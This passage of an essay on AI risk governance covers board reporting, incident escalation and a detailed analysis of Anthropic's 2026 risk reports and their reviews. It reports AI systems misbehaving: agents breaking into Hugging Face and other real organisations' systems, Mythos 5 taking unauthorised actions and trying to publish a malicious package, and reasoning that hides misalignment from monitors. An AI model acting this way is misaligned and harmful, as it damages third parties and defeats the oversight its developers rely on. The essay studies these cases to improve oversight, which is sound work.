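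The paper gives no single total because directors would hardly notice C in it. Expected deaths would add up to 20.1 a year, of which C accounts for 0.1. Directors still need to check the overall limit on mass-casualty events, but that check belongs in a separate table because eight risks, including C, share the limit.

Now compare a traffic-light version.

| Risk | Status | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Worse |
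| B | Amber | Worse |
| C | Green | Better |

C's green light depends on which figure the author compared with the limit. By the best estimates, A is over its limit, B is at its limit and C is within its limit. By the upper ends of the ranges, all three risks are red, and C is the worst, at about 27 times its limit. By the lower ends, all three are green. A director who sees only the colours can't tell which figure the author used, and would naturally spend the meeting on A and skip C.

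The colours also don't show the size of a breach, so A would be red at either $151 million or $1 billion. A worsening arrow for B might suggest that the model has become more dangerous, when deaths have grown only as fast as the model's use. And because the board isn't asked for a decision, it can "note" a red light at every meeting for a year without acting.

Traffic lights are still useful in a longer pack because they help a director with 40 risks to review decide where to start. Each colour should sit beside the estimate, range and limit, and the company should give every reader of the pack its rule for choosing the colour.

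### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most public information about who makes which decisions comes from the companies' own policies, which change often. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided on some safeguards and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint and remove some directors. Schuett notes that the board also had to approve changes to the policy.

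OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee for oversight, and its 2023 framework allowed the board to overrule senior management on certain decisions. OpenAI published the framework shortly after its board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost most of its own members in the backlash. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. As Schuett warns, too few details are public to know whether an internal auditor would have made a difference. But the episode suggests that a legal power to overrule executives is of limited use to directors who don't trust the information they receive.

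A company body at Google DeepMind approved safety cases. Schuett describes the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding its ethics principles. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a finding may have to pass through two organisations before it reaches Alphabet's directors.

Stelling and colleagues scored this part of companies' safety frameworks too. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, scoring 75% on that criterion, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, though some may have auditors that their frameworks don't mention.

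Governance was also where companies had the most room to improve. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without any new science.

### Incidents, near misses and escalation

A quarterly paper is too slow for some news, and it relies on estimates that real events may contradict. An incident is an event that caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the model gives a dangerous reply to a person in crisis and a friend prevents harm, that is a near miss for B.

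Near misses are useful because they are more common than deaths. Suppose the developer's estimate for B is right and the true toll rises by a fifth, from 20 deaths a year to 24. The yearly count would vary by about 4 or 5 through chance, so the developer couldn't distinguish the rise from bad luck. If the developer also records about 1,000 near misses a year, chance variation is only about 32, and a rise of a fifth, to 1,200, would be unmistakable.

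Near-miss counts can track the risk of deaths only if near misses lead to deaths at a fairly steady rate and staff record them consistently. A sudden rise might only mean that a new reporting form is easier to use. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count can also lower it by keeping near misses out of the records. It is better to reward teams for reporting and to use the count as a reason to investigate.

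Incidents should also change the estimates. If coroners linked 35 deaths to the model in one year, the mental health team would have to explain why its range for B stopped at 34. For C, a customer getting past two of the three safeguards before the last one stopped them would be more informative than another hundred test campaigns, because real attackers may not behave like testers.

Small incidents can matter most when they form a pattern. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but any company that investigates and closes 80 incidents separately could miss a common cause, so somebody needs to review them together.

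The developer should decide in advance which events to report to whom, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. Its rules might look like this.

| Event | Who must know, and when | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| An indicator crosses its threshold | The risk team, by the next working day | The risk's owner revises the estimate |
| Near misses rise well above their usual range | The chief risk officer, within a week | Staff look for a common cause |
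| A safeguard fails in live use, or somebody turns it off | The chief risk officer and chief executive, the same day | The affected product stops until the safeguard works |
| The model appears to have helped a real attempt at C | The chair of the board's risk committee and the authorities, within hours | The developer withdraws the model |

The employee who finds the problem should be able to report it directly to the people in the second column. If the report has to go through the manager whose product would stop, that manager has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

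### What companies must tell governments

Reports to governments follow different rules from reports to the board. As of December 2026, a large developer has to consider at least three sets of safety reporting rules.

| Rules | Status | Main reports | Deadline for the most serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public safety framework, reports on new models and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
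| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A safety framework and reports that cover internal use | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A framework that only says the company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which would also make their frameworks less useful to their own boards.

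The rules differ on which incidents count. A single death under B could count in the EU but probably not under SB 53, so the developer can't rely on a legal definition to decide when to escalate an incident internally. It should record every death and near miss, then work out which authorities to notify.

As Gomez and colleagues explain, the EU code also requires signatories to make somebody responsible for checking whether the company manages systemic risk adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The code doesn't require the person responsible for the check to be an internal auditor.

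The rules in California, New York and the EU all cover a developer's own use of its models, which a board can easily overlook if it assumes that risk begins at release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The guide sets out a single format for internal-use reports that would suit all three jurisdictions.

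Under one proposal, companies would write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should describe the safeguards and remaining risks and argue that the internal use is safe. It can generally focus on the most capable or riskiest model. Companies would share indicators about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence, because publishing them could help a dishonest employee.

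The example developer's board paper therefore needs another line, because none of A, B or C covers an employee who misuses an unreleased model, or a model that acts against instructions on the company's own network. If the board meets every three months, staff could start using a new model and release it six weeks later without the directors seeing an estimate. The board should require an internal-use report before staff get access, and say which directors must read it.

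In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is a single page. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

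- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor

This resembles the three lines model. Its most useful feature is the separate reports to the committee, because directors might still hear about the tester's objection from the auditor if an executive left it out of a summary. But the accord doesn't require the internal team to be independent of management, whereas Schuett's internal auditors would be.

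In early December, the companies agreed with the White House on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim for the board committee to have met.

OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside evaluators and says the work supports its commitments under the accord. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. These are substantial checks on models and safeguards, but as ITPro describes the agreements, none covers whether OpenAI's directors receive an accurate account of the results.

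Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so they will help write the rules their auditors apply. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended. An auditor could therefore confirm that the example developer's filter stops 99% of attacks, as designed, without asking whether the remaining 1% is too much.

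## How the risk reports published in 2026 reached their conclusions

Anthropic's risk reports are useful public examples of how a developer uses test results to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February, and the second, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August. Each covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use.

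The wording of the ratings predates the 2026 reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and identified nine routes to catastrophe, though a two-word rating shows little of that effort.

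In February, Anthropic assessed four threats. For each one, it described how the harm could happen, what its models could do and which safeguards it had, then rated the risk in words. It considered only the most severe harms, such as existential threats, so it would have excluded the example developer's A (fraud) and B (deaths after crisis conversations).

| Threat | February rating | August rating |
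|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

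A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's February table lists it as "very low". By August all four threats had the same basic rating, so a director couldn't use those ratings to decide which threat to ask about first.

### What "low" means

Anthropic's risk reports rate risk in words, and the February summary attaches no probabilities to the ratings, although Anthropic says the reports "quantify risk". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, thezvi (2026) doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

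In February, Anthropic put a number on severity by giving priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% of its previous level. If that likelihood were 1%, successful sabotage that just met this threshold would add half a percentage point. The risk from sabotage is that half point multiplied by the chance that sabotage succeeds. Sabotage therefore adds 1 in 20,000 to the likelihood of catastrophe if "very low" means a chance of 1 in 100, and 1 in 20 million if it means 1 in 100,000. Readers whose estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 could all agree with the rating.

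The August report has more numbers for novel weapons. As thezvi describes the estimate, Anthropic multiplies three probabilities:

- Each well-resourced group has a 1–10% chance of trying to create an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon.
- Each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success.
- A finished weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of causing a catastrophe, through deliberate use or by accident.

Multiplying the low figures for one group gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range for ten such groups combined.

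That range covers very different amounts of expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects at least ten times as much damage from a novel weapon. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the top of Anthropic's range implies expected damage of $400 billion a year and the bottom $1 billion. These figures seem to describe the whole threat, so they don't show how much of it comes from Anthropic's models.

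The blogger thinks the estimate is too low. He would expect large states to try more often if they believed they could succeed, and he points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. He is also suspicious of arguments that multiply the probabilities of several unlikely steps. These objections are reasonable, and he could make them only because Anthropic had published the steps.

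### The argument about misaligned models

Anthropic calls a model's reasoning misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Anthropic does not count honest mistakes as misaligned reasoning.

The February argument concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. It had four parts:

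- Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained this one gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Alignment tests found no such goals.
- The model wasn't capable of undermining those tests.
- It had limited ability to reason without leaving a record or to complete long software tasks.

Anthropic then applied this evidence to eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or distorting a government's decisions.

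Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a stronger model called Mythos Preview, has a simpler structure. A misaligned model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic judged the likelihood of an attempt mainly from alignment tests and the likelihood of success from its monitoring and security. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and worked more independently. For example, if a new model is half as likely to attempt harm but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half.

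By August the argument had grown to eight numbered claims. Anthropic divided misalignment into three kinds: forms it already knows about, unknown forms that appear across many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × portion of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

The formula is true by definition, as thezvi notes, so the conclusion depends on its inputs. Anthropic used verbal judgements as inputs. It considered harm from known misalignment low, and unknown misalignment across many situations very unlikely. It was less confident about misalignment that depends on context, because tests can miss the contexts that matter.

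Many of these judgements depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to hide misaligned reasoning or actions from the people checking them. If Claim 1 is wrong, reassuring test results may be weak evidence and safeguards may catch less, so several factors in the formula rise together. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

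Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring, a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic attempt and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that the three figures would be 10%, 50% and 90% if Claim 1 were false, which makes 4.5%. If Anthropic were 95% sure of Claim 1, the risk would be

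0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.045 ≈ 0.0023

or about 1 in 430. A 5% doubt about one claim makes the answer more than 20 times higher.

There is some reason to doubt the tests behind Claim 1, which rely partly on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic found that this reasoning had accidentally influenced the rewards in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can make its reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. Anthropic believes the error substantially reduced how well people could monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning.

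Claim 7 is that the list of eight ways of causing damage is sufficient. The blogger objects that ruling out eight dangers is weak evidence about others when the company chose the eight and designed its defences around them. He would give more weight to success against a danger the company hadn't planned for. This seems right, and the example developer has the same problem with its list of four kinds of mass-casualty event.

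### Why the rating rose to "low"

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

One source of that uncertainty was a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into open-source software. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the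 transcripts when it published its report.

Raising the rating was sensible. A surprise suggests that an argument's writers have misunderstood something, so the argument can deserve less trust even if no one can find a flaw in it. Estimates should include the possibility of such a misunderstanding, for the same reason that the weapons team's average for C (the mass-casualty attack) was seven times its middle guess.

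But "very low" is hard to reconcile with Claim 8, which is that there is a low risk from misalignment somebody introduces deliberately, for example by tampering with training data. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi points out, Claim 8 alone rules out a total of "very low" if "low" means more than "very low". He would be inclined to call the overall risk medium. The disagreement is hard to settle because there is no agreed level of risk for "very low", "low" or "medium".

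The decision was also contentious inside the company. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to the model's review, senior people argued on both sides. A board paper that contained only the rating "low" would have hidden this dispute, from which the directors might have learned more than from the rating.

### A gap that the February rating missed

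The rating for known weapons changed because of a gap in filtering. Anthropic's strongest models have filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters didn't run on the platforms that outside contractors used to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

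When Anthropic found the gap, it used another model to search the old transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

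The search results are fairly good evidence against sustained misuse. If an attacker had held five suspicious conversations and the search had an independent 50% chance of missing each one, it would have missed all five only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the search had a consistent blind spot. thezvi also argues that a single conversation could sometimes be enough for an attacker who is stuck on one problem.

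In its February report, Anthropic did not treat the feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise, so it counted the filters as protection for traffic that never passed through them. Better biology tests would not have fixed this error. Anthropic now assesses the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown problems of the same kind exist.

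A small gap can matter a lot when safeguards do most of the work. The example developer's safeguards stop 99% of attacks, which cuts C from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million a year. Suppose that 1% of attackers can use a channel without safeguards. C becomes

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000002

or about 1 in 5 million, which is over C's limit of 1 in 8 million. The unprotected 1% contributes as much risk as everyone else put together.

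Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons between the reports, from models that can "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that its models may provide significant uplift but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold.

### Reviews by METR and by Claude

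METR reviewed two of Anthropic's 2026 arguments, including the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded the February risk report and uses much of the same reasoning. METR (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but not with every claim supporting it. METR used its own measurements of the model and non-public evidence from Anthropic, so its agreement was partly independent.

Its review of the February section on automated research was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research fully, and part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low", for several reasons:

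- The survey was small and its answer options were too coarse.
- The wording of the questions could have influenced the answers, and earlier METR research had found that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- AI could speed up research dangerously before it fully automated it, and the argument overlooked this.

One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. Even if all 15 people in a random sample answered "no", up to 18% of the wider group might answer "yes". The last objection is the most important because better data wouldn't fix it. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher doesn't measure whether ten researchers with the model can do the work of twenty.

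METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had further test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field. The conclusion was probably right, but the published argument for it was inadequate. That is a problem for a board, which usually has only the argument and can't wait several months to see whether the conclusion holds.

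METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report and wrote a second assessment to cover the changes. The second assessment, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found the support inadequate. Anthropic's August report partly answers the criticism. It concludes that AI has not doubled the pace of progress, although the company's own research is significantly faster. It also uses CoBench, a test in which models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved.

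| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, an unreleased internal model | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic thinks would represent full replacement of its research staff | 85% |

These figures are more informative than a small survey but only mildly reassuring. Two more improvements as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would raise the score above 85%. Anthropic also removed problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score and makes the newer models look better by comparison.

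Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Anthropic also says its staff have no consensus on how likely a catastrophe from automated research is. Without that consensus, it is hard to know what "low" risk means beyond that nobody expects the catastrophe soon.

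The review by Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and noted a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It found the section on misalignment largely faithful but made three criticisms: one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports"; a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into training data; and Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. The company called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway, along with the review.

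The AI review is worth repeating because an AI reviewer can read far more internal material than a part-time director. But a model with strong covert capabilities could also write a misleading review, so AI review is a poor check on Claim 1, and human outsiders are especially needed for that claim. Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report, but the trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

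### From four ratings to one decision

Anthropic rates each threat separately and gives no combined rating in its February summary. In that summary, the company states that the risk is low for every threat, then concludes that its continued work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The section on overall risk and benefits takes up less than one page of a report that is at least 102 pages long.

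The total of four low risks isn't necessarily low. If "low" meant a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 1 in 250. Adding the risks might also count some harm twice, because Anthropic defines the severity of sabotage by how much it raises the likelihood of other catastrophes. If a model sabotaged safety research and thereby caused a disaster through automated research, that disaster could be counted under both sabotage and automated research.

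Anthropic's cost-benefit test weighs a risk rated "low" against benefits that have no figures attached, so it can't show which is larger. The benefits Anthropic lists include restricting access to powerful models, supporting safety laws and publishing information about risk. Suppose they were worth $50 billion a year. They would outweigh the expected damage from novel weapons at the bottom of Anthropic's range, which was $1 billion, but not at the top, which was $400 billion. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the result. The test would be more convincing if it stated in advance how high a risk rating would have to be for the company to fail.

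The reports do a better job of accounting for competitors. For each threat, Anthropic aims to assess how much risk the company adds to what other developers already cause, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment prevents the company from excusing a dangerous model by saying that its rivals have one too.

### OpenAI's threshold for Astra

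OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its misalignment risk had risen and that it had an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5. But Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly.

The two companies were answering different questions. OpenAI's rule tied its finding to an action, so doubt about Astra led directly to more safeguards. Anthropic's policy attaches plans to its capability thresholds, but a change from "very low" to "low" doesn't by itself require any action. But OpenAI's finding doesn't estimate how much harm Astra might do, and "cannot rule out" is a vague standard. A company can't completely rule out a 1% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, so it still has to decide how large a chance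 should count.

The choice of categories also matters. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks as one of its risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* doesn't give them their own chapter, although it attributes many of its changes to them. Anthropic had already restricted access to its strongest models because of their cyber abilities, but a director who read only the report's four ratings wouldn't have found one for cyberattacks, the risk that was delaying a competitor's flagship model.

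A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case before training continues or before staff use a new model, and stopping the work if the argument fails. A safety case has to support a claim fixed in advance, such as that the risk is below 1 in a million, whereas a risk report can end with any rating its writers choose.

Writing a safety case early is harder than writing one at release. Anthropic already holds a review before it deploys a model internally, and the one for Model 2 led it to start with limited use in places with better controls. But these reviews are short and consist mostly of discussions among senior staff, and most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, as thezvi explains. A safety case written during training would also rely on evidence from earlier versions, so it would need to include a margin for whatever the model learned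 next.

### What the incidents say about earlier ratings

The incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 didn't cause a catastrophe, so they can't directly show that a rating of "very low" was wrong. They also involved different conditions. AISI had removed the usual safeguards, so its result is closer to inherent risk, while Anthropic's ratings describe residual risk. Mythos 5 is also more capable than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used for its February rating.

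The gap in the biology filters is a fairer test of that rating because it already existed in February. It showed that one of the rating's assumptions was false.

Other incidents weaken the argument that repeated misbehaviour would probably come to light, which several of the August claims rely on. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet. In three cases, a model had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one case in 47,000 runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of finding one. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of the three until OpenAI's incident prompted the search.

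Of these incidents, Anthropic is most concerned by one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package on a public site. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model wasn't in a simulation, it still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm, so the mistaken belief does not fully explain its behavior.

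Suppose a board wants to know how far incidents like these should change its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It is unsure whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, and it assumes that a serious incident in testing is four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

| Observation in one year | Probability if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Effect on the odds |
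|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 99.999% | 99.9% | Shifts them by 0.1% toward the lower risk |
| A serious incident in testing | 20% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | Shifts them fourfold toward the higher risk |

If the board began 90% confident in the lower figure, its average estimate would rise from about 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 3,200 after the incident. A company can therefore be right to raise its risk rating after a harmless incident. It can be wrong to lower the rating because no catastrophe has happened, since a year without one would barely reduce the estimate.

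However, the fourfold ratio is an assumption, and the number of reported incidents depends partly on how hard companies look for them. Anthropic found three cases by searching old records, while a company that never searched would report none and seem safer.

Developers can't wait long enough to show from their track record alone that a catastrophe is very unlikely. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support a claim that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. Ten developers could pool their records and reach that total in 300 years, but only if their risks were independent and their models stayed the same. Models change much faster than that, and Anthropic replaced its most capable one within months of the February report.

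A developer can test some of the claims behind a rating within a year. The April update on Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment, and the example developer could attach a similar list to its rating for C. The list might include predictions that every customer's traffic will pass through the filters, that staff will detect any action against a real target within a day, and that no more than 1.25% of new test campaigns will succeed. If any of these predictions turned out to be wrong, the weapons team would have to recalculate C before the next board meeting.
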